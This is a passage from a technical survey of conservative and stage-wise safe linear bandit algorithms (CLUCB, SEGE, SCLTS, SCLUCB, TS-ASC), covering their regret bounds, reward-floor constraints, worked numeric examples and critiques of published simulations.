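Because CLUCB ignores the data from baseline rounds, its candidate rounds form an ordinary run of linear UCB on the contexts that arrived in those rounds. The first sum is therefore at most linear UCB's regret, which is of order d·√T·log T. Each term of the second sum is the gap between the best action and the baseline in that context. If Δ_max is the largest such gap and n_T is the number of baseline plays, then

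R(T) ≤ R(linear UCB) + n_T · Δ_max.

The safety constraint thus adds to the regret at most n_T, the number of baseline plays, times the largest gap. Kazerouni and colleagues' main technical result is an upper bound on n_T that does not depend on T.

### Why the baseline plays run out

As with Conservative UCB, the argument starts from the last round in which the algorithm falls back on the baseline. Suppose that before this round it has played the baseline n times and candidates m times. The test has just failed, and rearranging it gives

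α · (baseline's total reward so far) < (baseline's total in the m + 1 candidate rounds) − (worst-case total of the m + 1 candidates).

The count of m + 1 includes the candidate that CLUCB has just rejected.

The left side grows with every round. If the baseline's reward is at least r_min in every context, the left side is at least αr_min(n + m + 1).

The right side is what the candidates appear to have cost. Each candidate had the highest upper bound in its round, so its upper bound was at least the true reward of the best action, which exceeds the baseline's by at least some Δ_min ≥ 0. A candidate can therefore fall below the baseline only because of uncertainty. The total uncertainty over m + 1 candidates grows roughly as √(m + 1), since each trial narrows the ellipsoid. With c = √λ·S + R, where S bounds the length of θ* and R the noise, these steps lead to

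αr_min · n ≤ 8dc · log(2(m + 1)/δ) · √(m + 1) − (m + 1)(Δ_min + αr_min).

The first term on the right grows roughly as a square root and the second grows linearly. The right side therefore rises at first, reaches a maximum and then becomes negative. However large m becomes, n cannot exceed that maximum divided by αr_min. Without the logarithm, the maximum would be 16d²c²/(Δ_min + αr_min). With it, the final bound is

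n_T ≤ 1 + 114 d²c² / [ αr_min(Δ_min + αr_min) ] · [ log( 62dc / (√δ(Δ_min + αr_min)) ) ]².

The preprint by Kazerouni and colleagues omits the factor αr_min from the denominator in this theorem. The factor belongs there because the proof ends with a bound on αr_min times the number of baseline plays. The conference version includes it.

Kazerouni and colleagues present the constant limit as an improvement on Conservative UCB, whose extra regret contains a factor of log T. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* reports an algorithm for bandits without contexts that also removes this factor.

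However, the constant can be very large. In the two-context example, r_min is 0.30, and if A is the best action in both contexts, Δ_min is 0.12. With four features, c = 2 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives an upper bound of about 217 million baseline plays. The theorem shows that the cautious phase ends but gives no useful estimate of how long it lasts.

The bound can also grow when the baseline's gap varies between contexts. If the gap is the same in every context, the extra regret is at most of order d²/(αr_min), because the gaps in the numerator and denominator cancel. If the baseline is optimal in some contexts and poor in others, Δ_min is zero and the bound becomes d²Δ_max/(αr_min)². A candidate tried where the baseline is optimal cannot earn more than the baseline, so it adds at most the slack to the budget, but the bound counts every fallback as a loss of Δ_max.

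### How much of this cost is unavoidable

The lower bound of Wu and colleagues also applies to linear bandits, because a bandit with separate actions is a linear bandit in which each action has its own feature. For some problems with d features, the constraint forces any learner to have regret of order at least d/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the baseline's mean. CLUCB's upper bound with a constant gap is of order d²/(αμ₀), which is larger by a factor of d.

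*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) improves the lower bound for separate actions and proves new lower bounds for conservative linear bandits. The central step is to calculate how much budget the learner must build up by playing the baseline. In outline, exploration unavoidably loses some reward relative to the baseline, and dividing that loss by αμ₀, the budget gained from one baseline play, gives the number of baseline plays needed. This explains why 1/α appears in both the upper and lower bounds.

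### When the baseline's reward is unknown

Kazerouni and colleagues also give a version for a learner that does not know the baseline's expected rewards, which they call CLUCB2. The baseline's rewards appear on both sides of the constraint, and cancelling what the two sides share leaves

(total of candidates, including a′) + α · (baseline's total in baseline rounds) ≥ (1 − α) · (baseline's total in candidate rounds, including this one).

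CLUCB2 replaces the two totals on the left with their lower bounds over the confidence set and the total on the right with its upper bound. It plays the candidate if the inequality still holds. The user must also supply r_min, because the algorithm uses n · r_min for the baseline's total in baseline rounds whenever that is higher than the lower bound from the data.

This test is more cautious than necessary. It takes the worst case of each total separately, so it may combine three different weight vectors, at most one of which can be the true one. Because the whole constraint is linear in θ, taking a single minimum of the left side minus the right side would also guarantee safety and would reject fewer candidates.

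Unlike CLUCB, CLUCB2 also learns from rounds in which it plays the baseline action. It requires each new confidence set to lie inside the previous one. The proof relies on this requirement, but it can increase the computation. Kazerouni and colleagues suggest dropping it after many rounds, when the sets become nested without it.

CLUCB2's regret has the same dependence on T as CLUCB's, but its extra term is of order d²Δ_max/(αr_min)² regardless of the smallest gap. The proof for CLUCB gains Δ_min per candidate by comparing the candidate's upper bound with the baseline's known reward. CLUCB2 has only an upper bound for the baseline, which may be as high as the candidate's, so its proof doesn't get this gain. In the two-context example, not knowing the baseline's rewards makes this part of the bound five times as large, because the factor 1/[αr_min(Δ_min + αr_min)], which is 222, is replaced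 by 1/(αr_min)², which is 1,111.

### The simulation

Kazerouni and colleagues compared CLUCB with linear UCB on 100 actions with four features each. They drew the features and the weights from a normal distribution, kept only actions with a positive mean, and took the 10th best action as the baseline. The noise had a standard deviation of 1. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each.

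CLUCB played the baseline at first, and its average regret per round stayed flat before falling towards that of linear UCB. The flat phase was shorter for larger values of α. During the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB met the constraint at every value of α tested, whereas linear UCB, which does not check the constraint, violated it in a substantial share of rounds, especially when α was small. Linear UCB also had much higher regret in the earliest rounds because it tried some very poor actions.

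The results support the safety check and suggest that the cautious phase is far shorter than the theorem allows. But the actions, their features and the baseline's reward stayed the same throughout each run. The simulation therefore did not test CLUCB's ability to handle a baseline that changes with the context, which is what distinguishes it from Conservative UCB.

### A tighter test and a different choice of action

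*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon et al.) examines why conservative algorithms play the baseline for so long. It simulates a version of Conservative UCB that knows the true budget, which a real learner cannot know. This version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while the real Conservative UCB had much higher regret. Most of the extra regret in that simulation therefore came from pessimistic estimates of the budget rather than from the constraint itself.

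Their algorithm changes two things. They also named it CLUCB2, although it is unrelated to the method for unknown baselines.

The first change concerns past plays. CLUCB works out what past candidates were worth from its estimate of θ*, and the margin on that total grows with the number of features. Garcelon and colleagues add up the rewards the learner actually received and subtract a margin for luck:

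ψ = R√(2mℓ) + ⅔ℓ, where ℓ = log(3m²/δ) and m is the number of plays other than the baseline.

The noise in each round averages zero whichever action the learner chose, so this margin does not depend on the number of features. The learner needs the ellipsoid only for the action it is about to play. With 100 features, unit-length feature vectors and weights, noise of 0.1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the margin after 10,000 plays is about 86, while the ellipsoid's margin can reach about 450. With a slack of 0.05 per round, the learner would need more than 7,000 baseline plays to make up the difference. The new margin is not always smaller, and Garcelon and colleagues could not prove an improvement in the order of the regret.

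The second change is that the new algorithm tests every action instead of a single candidate, which gives it the whole estimated feasible set. It then plays the action in that set with the highest upper bound, or the baseline if none of those upper bounds exceeds the baseline's reward. Testing every action adds little computation, because finding the highest upper bound already requires a calculation for each one.

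They generated 70 problems with ten actions each and rewards of 0 or 1, with the fourth best action as the baseline and α = 0.05. They ran each problem 40 times, for a million rounds each time, and reported results for the problem on which their full method improved least on Conservative UCB. On that problem, the new budget test alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%.

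In linear problems with 30 actions and 100 features, the smallest gain was 38%, and nearly all of it came from the choice of action. The budget test barely helped on that problem, although it should matter most when there are many features. Garcelon and colleagues suggest that the ellipsoid already accounts to some extent for the correlation between actions. But averaged over all 70 linear problems, the new budget test reduced regret.

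Another experiment used the Jester dataset of joke ratings. The learner had to find a new user's favourites among 40 jokes, with α = 0.01, and the new algorithm had less than half of CLUCB's regret. The rewards came from a linear model fitted to the ratings, plus artificial noise, so the experiment does not show how the algorithms perform when real ratings depart from the model.

The new rule for choosing an action can also increase regret. They argue that it is never worse than the old rule, because the chosen action might beat the baseline. On desktops in the four-action example, A fails the test in the first round, but B passes and has an upper bound of 0.52, above b's 0.50. The new rule therefore plays B, which has a regret of 0.14 per play, compared with 0.12 for b, and adds only 0.01 to the worst-case budget, where b would add 0.05. If the estimates stay as they are and the learner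 keeps Conservative UCB's budget test, it plays B 107 times before it can try A without interruption, compared with 22 plays of b under the old rule. The regret from these rounds is about 15 instead of 2.64. The example is extreme, because B is well measured and slightly worse than b, but it shows that the new rule does not help in every problem.

Garcelon and colleagues also studied the case where a manager checks the total only at fixed intervals. The learner may then count the slack it would earn by playing the baseline until the next check. On desktops, with a check every 100 rounds, this adds 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 to the slack in the first round, enough for even C to pass. If the checks are far enough apart, the extra term in the regret bound disappears. However, the running total may fall below the minimum between checks. If the checks can come at any time, the learner again has to meet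 the constraint in every round.

### When the learner sees only a forecast

In *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) adapted CLUCB to the case where the learner sees only a probability distribution over contexts, as when a farmer chooses a seed variety knowing the season's forecast but not its weather. They replace each action's feature vector with its average over the distribution. Because the reward is linear in the features, the average features give the average reward, and the rest of CLUCB's test stays the same.

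The safety guarantee does not follow from this test. The stated constraint covers the contexts that actually occur, but the test checks only averages over the forecast. Suppose a dry and a wet season are equally likely, and a new variety earns 0.9 in a dry season and 0.1 in a wet one, while the farmer's usual variety always earns 0.5. The new variety's average is 0.5, above the floor of 0.45, so it passes in the first season even if the learner knows θ* exactly. If the season is wet, the total is 0.1 and the stated constraint fails. The method can protect the expected yield given the forecasts, which may not be enough for a farmer who cannot survive one bad season.

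Hidden contexts also increase regret. A lemma by Lin and colleagues gives the increase as 4√(2m·log(1/δ)), where m is the number of rounds in which the learner plays its own candidate. Since baseline plays stop after a limited number of rounds, m grows with T, and the extra regret grows as √T, although Lin and colleagues describe it as constant.

They tested the method on a model fitted to 2,158 maize yields, covering 24 varieties at 22 locations. Over 1,000 rounds, linear UCB with known contexts had the lowest regret, followed by CLUCB with known contexts and then the version with hidden contexts. They reported only regret, so the experiment does not show how often yields under the actual weather broke the constraint.

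### Gains in one context can pay for losses in another

When the constraint applies to reward summed over contexts, gains for one group of users can offset losses for another. Suppose visitors alternate between phones and desktops, and a learner gives every phone visitor A and every desktop visitor C. Each pair of visits earns 0.496 + 0.30 = 0.796. The constraint requires only 0.72, so this policy satisfies it indefinitely. The total is 0.5% below the baseline's 0.80, but desktop visitors receive 40% less than they would under the baseline.

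CLUCB would not continue like this forever, because its regret grows only roughly as √T. This eventually protects large groups but does little for small ones. If a group makes up 1% of 10,000 visitors, it has 100 members, and √T is also 100. Even leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner could choose badly for every one of them without exceeding the regret bound.

Small groups may also receive more of the exploration. If few other visitors share their features, the learner has little data on them, so its confidence intervals are wide and untested actions get high upper bounds. Meanwhile, the common contexts build up the budget that allows those trials. The later case of video uploads at Facebook covers measured harm to subgroups.

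A company could stop such transfers between groups by keeping a separate budget for each group. The learner could then explore within a group only after that group had built up its own budget, which would take a long time for a small group. Within a group, some visitors would still lose expected reward so that others could gain, because only a floor in every round protects each visitor's expected reward.

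## Safe linear bandits with a reward floor in every round

A separate budget for each group would still let a learner offset one visitor's loss with another visitor's gain. A reward floor in every round prevents this. Khezeli and Bitar designed an algorithm for this constraint called SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation). Moradipari and colleagues later designed SCLTS and SCLUCB, where SCL stands for "stage-wise conservative linear". TS stands for Thompson sampling, which draws a random weight vector near the current estimate in each round and plays the action that would be best under it.

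All three algorithms use the test on lower bounds introduced earlier. With r_b for the baseline's expected reward in the current round, it reads

⟨θ̂, φ⟩ − β‖φ‖_V⁻¹ ≥ (1 − α) · r_b.

The right-hand side of SEGE's inequality is a fixed threshold below the baseline's reward, so surplus from earlier rounds does not count. In the four-action example, a learner that has played b 10,000 times has accumulated 500 more reward than the cumulative constraint requires, and CLUCB could use that surplus to try A. Under the per-round test, A stays excluded because its lower bound of 0.41 is below 0.45.

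When there are few actions, the learner computes the set by evaluating the formula for each one. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Stochastic Bandits with Context Distribution and Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) defines the constraint using joint features of the action and context, so the learner repeats the calculation for each new context.

When the actions form a continuous set, SCLTS is easy to compute because it maximises a linear function over a convex feasible set. SCLUCB maximises an upper bound that is a convex function of the action, and Khezeli and Bitar point out that this problem is NP-hard in general. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* calls the same maximisation a convex problem, but it would be one only if the function were being minimised.

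### Learning starts next to the baseline

Both papers avoid A's permanent exclusion by assuming that the actions form a continuous set, like the doses in a mixture of drugs, and that the expected reward is linear in the doses. A learner can then take a small step away from the baseline and calculate in advance the most reward it could lose by doing so.

Let φ_b be the baseline action's feature vector and ζ a random direction of length 1. When SCLTS has nothing better to play, it plays the blend

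φ = (1 − ρ)φ_b + ρζ.

The true weights have length at most S, so the direction ζ cannot earn less than −S. The blend's expected reward is therefore at least (1 − ρ)r_b − ρS. Setting this equal to the floor, (1 − α)r_b, gives the largest step that is always safe:

ρ = αr_b / (S + r_b).

With r_b = 0.50, α = 0.1 and S = 1, the step is 1/30. In the worst direction, the blend's reward is 29/30 × 0.50 − 1/30 = 0.45, which equals the floor. If the baseline's reward varies between rounds, Moradipari and colleagues use its lowest value in the numerator of the step formula and its highest in the denominator.

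This guarantee holds with certainty from the first round because it does not depend on data or the confidence ellipsoid. It still relies on S, so if the true weights had length 1.5 and the user had set S to 1, the same blend could earn as little as 0.433.

Repeated plays of b give information only in the direction of φ_b, so the blend includes a random direction to add a little information in every direction.

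SEGE uses the same idea with a slightly different step. Its action set is an ellipsoid, and it blends the baseline with a random point of that set. If the set is a ball of radius h, any two actions are at most 2h apart, so their rewards differ by at most 2hS. A step of ρ = slack/(2hS) is therefore safe. Once some action has a lower bound on its reward at least as high as the baseline's known reward, SEGE explores around the action with the highest lower bound instead of the baseline. Neither algorithm increases ρ as data arrive, although a smaller confidence set would often allow it.

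### Actions that do not blend

Zonlex cannot show a visitor a mixture of 29 parts current landing page and one part new page. If the actions are separate and share no features, the learner can only try a new action in full, so the permanent exclusion remains. The learner plays b forever unless earlier data have already shown that some alternative meets the reward floor.

A learner can blend separate actions by choosing between them at random, but this weakens the guarantee. Pacchiano and colleagues study a constraint of this kind, which limits the average of a separate cost over the learner's random choice. If the same kind of constraint applied to the rewards of the four actions, which lie between 0 and 1, a learner could play A with probability 0.1 and b otherwise, because the average reward would be at least 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 even if A earned nothing. That gives about 1,000 trials of A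 in 10,000 rounds, far more than the 127 the learner needs. However, a visitor assigned A receives only A, which may be worth less than 0.45. A clinic that already knew C was worth 0.30 could assign it to each patient with probability 0.25 and still satisfy this constraint. On average, one patient in four would then receive C, as under the cumulative constraint.

Shared features can help even without blending, as when trials of A on phones, where it was safe, narrowed its interval on desktops. In *Distributed Multi-Task Learning*, the learner plays the plain baseline action whenever its own choice fails the test. These rounds can still produce useful data if the baseline policy's actions vary enough across contexts. If the baseline always played the same vector, the learner would not learn enough for its own choice to pass the test.

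### Why the set can be empty at first

Before the first round, θ̂ is zero and V is λI, so every action has a lower bound of −β‖φ‖/√λ. This bound is negative and the floor is positive, so every action fails the test. Even the baseline fails, although the learner knows its reward, because the test uses a lower bound computed from the ellipsoid, as it does for any other action. The four-action table avoided this problem because it used b's known reward directly.

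Suppose λ = 1, β stays at 2 and φ_b has length 1. The baseline passes the test once the margin on its reward is below the slack of 0.05, which takes about 1,700 blended plays. The set is then no longer empty, but it may contain only actions close to the baseline.

A learner that started choosing from the set at this point might never choose an action outside it. In the four-action example, the set {b, B} is not empty, and SCLUCB's rule for choosing within it would pick B, whose upper bound of 0.52 is higher. Playing B would then add 0.14 to the regret each round for as long as A stayed outside the set. SCLTS and SCLUCB therefore keep playing blends until they are sure that the set contains the best action.

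### How much data makes the best action eligible

The eigenvalues of V measure how much data the learner has in different directions. The smallest, λ_min, corresponds to the direction the learner has explored least. Moradipari and colleagues derive a threshold for λ_min. If λ_min is at least this threshold and the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the best action is certain to be in the set.

Let φ* be the best action, r* its expected reward and κ = r* − r_b the baseline's gap. The derivation has three steps:

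1. φ* passes the test if ⟨θ̂, φ*⟩ − β‖φ*‖_V⁻¹ ≥ (1 − α)r_b.
2. The estimate ⟨θ̂, φ*⟩ is at most β‖φ*‖_V⁻¹ below r*. So φ* certainly passes if r* − 2β‖φ*‖_V⁻¹ ≥ (1 − α)r_b, which is the same as 2β‖φ*‖_V⁻¹ ≤ κ + αr_b.
3. No feature vector is longer than L, so ‖φ*‖_V⁻¹ is at most L/√λ_min.

Together these give

λ_min ≥ ( 2Lβ / (κ + αr_b) )².

The denominator is the gap between the floor and the best action's reward. Because κ is unknown, the learner uses a lower bound κ_l. With L = 1, β = 2 and κ_l = αr_b = 0.05, the condition is λ_min ≥ (4/0.1)² = 1,600. If the baseline could already be optimal, the learner has to set κ_l to zero, which raises the requirement to 6,400.

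Moradipari and colleagues assume that the same actions are available in every round, but the three steps do not depend on this assumption. If κ_l and αr_b are the smallest values over all contexts, the condition ensures that each context's set contains the best action for that context.

If the set is empty, it does not contain φ*, so λ_min is below the threshold. The separate check for an empty set in SCLTS and SCLUCB is therefore redundant while the ellipsoid is valid.

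If ζ is equally likely to point in any direction, a blended play adds ρ²/d on average in the least explored direction, where d is the number of features. With two features and ρ = 1/30, this is 1/1,800 per play, so the learner needs about 2.9 million blended plays to reach 1,600. Small steps keep each round safe, but the information they yield shrinks with the square of the step size. Halving the tolerance α roughly quadruples the number of plays when κ_l is large compared with αr_b, and multiplies it by sixteen when κ_l is zero. Under the cumulative constraint, halving α only doubles the extra regret of Conservative UCB.

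The best action usually passes the test long before the eigenvalue condition allows SCLTS to choose it. Suppose the actions fill a circle of radius 1, the baseline earns 0.50 and the best action earns 0.55. If the estimate is accurate, the best action passes after about 125,000 blended plays, while the eigenvalue condition requires 23 times as many. Moradipari and colleagues remark that the set needs to grow only towards the best action. But the learner does not know where that is, and a condition on λ_min requires data in all directions.

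The condition is strict enough that, once it holds, SCLUCB no longer needs the feasible set for safety. Ordinary linear UCB, which does not enforce the floor, picks an action whose upper bound is at least r*, so the action's true reward is at least r* − 2βL/√λ_min. Once λ_min meets the condition, this is at least r* − (κ + αr_b) = (1 − α)r_b, which is the floor. Moradipari and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their inequality. The argument does not extend to SCLTS, because Thompson sampling can draw weights from outside the ellipsoid.

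The feasible set would be more useful to SCLUCB during the long wait. A learner could, for example, explore with the feasible action that has the widest interval instead of using blends of a fixed size.

### Order √T against order log T

SEGE exploits by playing the greedy action, the one that would be best if θ̂ were correct. It does so only if that action's lower bound reaches the threshold and λ_min ≥ c√t, where t is the round number and the user chooses c. Otherwise it plays a blend. The lower-bound test alone keeps the greedy plays safe, because c is unrelated to the floor.

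| | SEGE | SCLTS | SCLUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action when exploiting | Best under θ̂, if it passes the test | Best in the feasible set under randomly drawn weights | Highest upper bound in the feasible set |
| Required λ_min | c√t | (2Lβ / (κ_l + αr_b))² | (2Lβ / (κ_l + αr_b))² |
| Number of blended plays | order √T | order log T | order log T |
| Regret | √T · log T | √T · (log T)^1.5 | √T · log T |
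| Type of regret bound | On average | With high probability | With high probability |
| Actions | An ellipsoid | Any bounded convex set containing the unit ball | Any bounded convex set containing the unit ball |

The number of blended plays depends on the threshold λ_min must reach, because each blend adds a roughly constant amount to λ_min. SEGE's threshold grows as √t, so it needs on the order of √T blends. The threshold for SCLTS and SCLUCB grows as β², which is logarithmic in t.

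Moradipari and colleagues rightly present the smaller number of blends as an improvement on SEGE, but part of the difference comes from how SEGE exploits. Its greedy actions are not chosen to gain information, so it has to explore separately. SCLUCB keeps learning while it exploits because it favours actions with wide confidence intervals, and SCLTS does so through its random draws.

The proof for SEGE also relies on the ellipsoid's curved boundary. Because of the curvature, a small error in the weights shifts the greedy action only slightly, and the loss in reward is proportional to the square of the error. When λ_min is at least c√t, the average squared error is at most of order log t/√t, and summing over T rounds gives a regret bound of order √T · log T. If λ_min grew only as log t, the same argument would not show that the error goes to zero, and the regret bound would be linear in T.

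Making fewer blended plays does not reduce the order of the total regret, because the exploiting rounds already contribute about √T. Both SEGE and SCLUCB therefore have regret of order √T · log T. SCLTS uses a rule that is easier to compute than SCLUCB's, but its regret bound grows roughly as d^1.5 in the number of features d, whereas SCLUCB's grows as d.

The safety guarantees also differ slightly. SEGE permits a risk δₜ in each round, so covering all rounds at once requires the risks to have a small sum. They can shrink as fast as e^(−K√t), for some constant K, without changing the order of the regret bound. SCLTS and SCLUCB use an ellipsoid that is valid in all rounds at once with high probability.

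The constants may matter more than the orders when choosing an algorithm in practice. In the example with 2.9 million blended plays, SCLTS would never exploit for a company with a million visitors. SEGE can start exploiting earlier if the user sets c low, because its lower-bound test still protects the reward floor, but the constant in its regret bound depends on c.

### What the simulations show

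Khezeli and Bitar tested SEGE on a disc of actions with radius 1 and centre (1, 1). The true weights were (0.6, 0.8), the baseline action was (1.2, 1.9) and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The baseline earned 2.24 and the best action earned 2.40. The floor was 80% of the baseline's reward, or 1.792. The step ρ was 0.224, the largest their formula allows.

With these settings, a blend around the baseline earns 2.05 on average, which is 0.35 less per round than the best action, while the plain baseline earns 0.16 less. In its worst direction, a blend earns 1.83, which is still above the floor.

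The condition λ_min ≥ c√t, with c = 0.5, takes roughly 390 blended rounds to satisfy. Even if the estimate were exact by then, the greedy action's lower bound would be only about 1.56, and the action would fail the test. It would first pass after roughly 800 rounds. Khezeli and Bitar plot the estimated feasible set at seven points between rounds 250 and 50,000, and the set grows gradually from near the baseline.

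They ran CLUCB on the same problem, after replacing the disc with a fine grid of points on its boundary to make the upper bounds computable. The grid changed the best available reward by at most 0.003. SEGE's regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first, then more slowly as SEGE played the greedy action more often, so the stricter constraint increased regret mainly at the start in this problem. The problem is also fairly mild, because the baseline is within 7% of the best action and there is little to gain from exploring.

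Moradipari and colleagues compared their algorithms with SEGE on a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with noise of 0.1, α = 0.2 and 100 runs. SEGE's regret grew faster at first and varied much more between problems. For SCLUCB, they replaced the ellipsoidal confidence set with one of a different shape that is easier to compute with, so the experiment did not test the version in the proof. They also ran SCLTS for 10,000 rounds with different values of the tolerance α, and its regret was lower when α was larger.

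In another experiment, the baseline action was (0.6, 0.5) and the true weights were (0.5, 0.4), so the baseline reward was 0.50. The floor was 0.40. SCLTS earned about 0.475 per round at first and moved to better actions within 3,000 rounds. Its reward never fell below the floor.

This result does not fit the published eigenvalue condition. The best action earns 0.64, so κ + αr_b is 0.24, and β is at least 1 with the paper's settings of λ = 1 and S = 1. The condition therefore requires λ_min to be at least 69. With the published step of 1/15, λ_min would average about 8 after 3,000 blended plays and could not exceed 14.3, so SCLTS would still have been playing only blends. The simulation probably used a looser condition than the proof requires. If so, it supports the general method but not the guarantee that the best action is already in the set.

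### Sharing the cost of exploration

In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, N agents all play the same action and share their rewards with their neighbours in a network. Averaging N rewards reduces the noise term in β by a factor of √N. The blend and the eigenvalue condition are otherwise the same as in SCLUCB. The agents can have different true weights, but the floor applies only to the reward averaged over all agents, so one agent's users can receive less than the floor in every round.

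*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* studies many related problems whose weight vectors depend on the same few features. The learner plays blends in a first stage, estimates the shared features and then plays greedily, without computing a feasible set. This can be safe for the same reason ordinary UCB is safe under the eigenvalue condition. If each estimated weight vector is within ε of the truth, the greedy action earns at least r* − 2Lε, which is above the floor once ε is small enough. But the proof assumes that the actions' features look like random draws from a Gaussian. The paper describes this assumption as restrictive after the first stage, when the learner chooses its actions deliberately.

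### When the baseline's reward is unknown

SEGE needs only a lower limit on the baseline's reward. Khezeli and Bitar observe that every action has one, because no action can earn less than −S times its length. Using this limit removes the need for past data, but the reward floor must then lie below it. For the baseline in their simulation, the limit is −2.25 and the actual reward is 2.24, so the floor would be too low to offer useful protection.

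Moradipari and colleagues keep the floor at a fraction of the baseline's true reward, which they estimate from the data. Their algorithm for this case, SCLTS2, accepts an action if the lower confidence bound on its reward is at least (1 − α) times the upper confidence bound on the baseline's reward. SCLTS2 still requires the baseline's lowest possible reward as an input, which it uses to set the proportions of the blends.

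They conclude that not knowing the baseline's reward increases regret by only a constant factor of (2 − α)². With α = 0.1, this factor raises the required λ_min from 1,600 to 5,776. But SCLTS2 also needs a smaller step, αr_l/(S + 1), where r_l is the baseline's lowest reward. In the example, this lowers ρ from 1/30 to 1/40. Together, the two changes raise the number of blended plays from about 2.9 million to 18.5 million, a factor of 6.4.

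Part of this loss is avoidable. SCLTS2 bounds the two sides of the constraint separately, as Kazerouni and colleagues do in their method for unknown baselines. Taking a single minimum of their difference would again reject fewer actions. The following joint test for the per-round floor is in neither paper, but it follows directly from the linear model.

The floor requires ⟨θ*, φ_a⟩ ≥ (1 − α)⟨θ*, φ_b⟩. Moving everything to one side gives

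⟨θ*, g⟩ ≥ 0, where g = φ_a − (1 − α)φ_b.

This is a statement about a single vector g, so its lowest value over the ellipsoid has the usual formula. The joint test accepts action a if

⟨θ̂, g⟩ − β‖g‖_V⁻¹ ≥ 0.

If the ellipsoid contains θ*, any action that passes this test is feasible. The test is also never stricter than separate bounds, which subtract a total margin of β(‖φ_a‖_V⁻¹ + (1 − α)‖φ_b‖_V⁻¹). By the triangle inequality, that margin is at least β‖g‖_V⁻¹.

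In an example with invented numbers, θ̂ = (0.5, 0.1), φ_b = (1, 0), φ_a = (1, 0.2), V = diag(100, 25), β = 1 and α = 0.1.

| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | a is worth at least 0.520 − 0.108 = 0.412; the floor may be as high as 0.9 × (0.500 + 0.100) = 0.540 | Reject a |
| Joint test | g = (0.1, 0.2), which gives 0.070 − 0.041 = 0.029 | Accept a |

The two actions have the same first feature, so an error in the first weight raises or lowers both rewards together. Most of this shared error cancels in g, whose first entry is only 0.1. The separate bounds use a low first weight for a and a high one for b.

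Separate bounds can even reject the baseline, which can never violate a floor set at 90% of its own reward. In this example, the baseline's lower bound is 0.400, below the possible floor of 0.540. For the baseline, g is αφ_b, so the joint test accepts the baseline whenever its lower bound is not negative.

The joint test can also help when the learner knows the baseline's reward. If the learner knows that b earns 0.50, the standard test rejects a because a's lower bound of 0.412 is below the floor of 0.45. The joint test accepts a without using b's known reward. Both tests are valid under the same ellipsoid, so a learner can accept any action that passes either one.

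The gain depends on how much the two actions have in common. When their features are unrelated, little of the uncertainty cancels. If b's reward in the four-action example were known only as 0.50 ± 0.05, A would still fail both tests, falling 0.085 below the floor with separate bounds and 0.045 below it with the joint test.

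## Video uploads at Facebook, where a second metric is protected

The floors so far protect the same quantity that the learner is trying to increase. Many services also want to avoid damaging a second metric while they improve the first. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (Daulton, Singh and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem on Facebook's video uploads. When a user shares a video, the platform chooses the upload quality. Higher quality makes the file larger and the upload slower, so a dropped connection or an impatient user is more likely to end it early. The reward comes from quality, and the protected metric is whether the upload succeeds.

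Write c(x, a) for the expected value of the protected metric, which here is the probability of success. The constraint applies to every upload separately:

c(x, a) ≥ (1 − α) · c(x, b),

where b is the quality that the current production policy would choose in context x.

### Filtering the actions with one drawn model

Daulton and colleagues call their algorithm TS-ASC, for Thompson sampling with auxiliary safety constraints. It maintains a posterior, which is a probability distribution over models given the data so far. Each model predicts the reward and the protected metric for every action in every context. In each round, TS-ASC does the following:

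1. It draws one model at random from the posterior.
2. It looks up the action b that the baseline policy would take in the current context.
3. It keeps every action whose protected metric, under the drawn model, is at least (1 − α) times that of b. These actions are the estimated feasible set.
4. It plays the action in this set with the highest reward under the drawn model.
5. It observes both metrics and updates the posterior.

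The learner computes both sides of the comparison in step 3 from the drawn model, so it does not need to know the baseline's performance in advance. As long as the baseline's drawn value is not negative, the baseline also passes the test, so the set is not empty.

In an invented example, the baseline uploads at 480p on every connection and the tolerance is α = 0.02. A successful upload gives a reward of 1 at 480p and 1.5 at 720p. The example assumes the drawn model is correct.

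| Connection | Success at 480p (baseline) | Floor | Success at 720p | Expected reward, 480p | Expected reward, 720p | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95% | 93.1% | 94% | 0.95 | 1.41 | 720p |
| Slow | 80% | 78.4% | 70% | 0.80 | 1.05 | 480p |

Plain Thompson sampling would choose 720p on both connections because its expected reward is higher on both. The filter removes 720p only on the slow connection. A single threshold for all uploads would work poorly. A threshold of 78.4% would allow the success rate on fast connections to fall by more than 16 points, and one of 93.1% would reject even the baseline on slow connections.

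### Why the filter needs a second metric

If the reward and the protected metric were the same, the filter would never change the choice. Write r̃ for the reward under the drawn model and ã for the action that maximises it. Then

r̃(x, ã) ≥ r̃(x, b) ≥ (1 − α) · r̃(x, b).

This repeats the earlier proof that the best action is feasible under a single metric, with the drawn model in place of the true rewards. So ã always passes the feasibility check, and TS-ASC becomes plain Thompson sampling. But the drawn model may be wrong, so the chosen action's true reward may be far below the floor.

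CLUCB avoids this problem because it tests its candidate on a lower bound, so the candidate can fail the test. TS-ASC would not protect Zonlex, because Zonlex wants to protect the same revenue it is trying to increase.

### Why one draw gives no guarantee

TS-ASC checks the constraint under a single model, whereas a test on lower bounds checks it under every model in the confidence set. We can compare the two using the four actions from the running example, treating their numbers as values of the protected metric and keeping the floor at 0.45. We assume that each action's posterior is normal and that the margins in the original table are three standard deviations wide, as they would be with β = 3 and noise of standard deviation 1. The last two columns give the chance that an action passes the filter in any one round.

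| Action | True value | Truly feasible at α = 0.1 | Lower-bound test at α = 0.1 | Passes a draw, α = 0.1 | Passes a draw, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.50 | yes | accepts | always | always |
| A | 0.62 | yes | rejects | 99% | 95% |
| B | 0.48 | yes | accepts | almost always | 16% |
| C | 0.30 | no | rejects | 59% | 36% |

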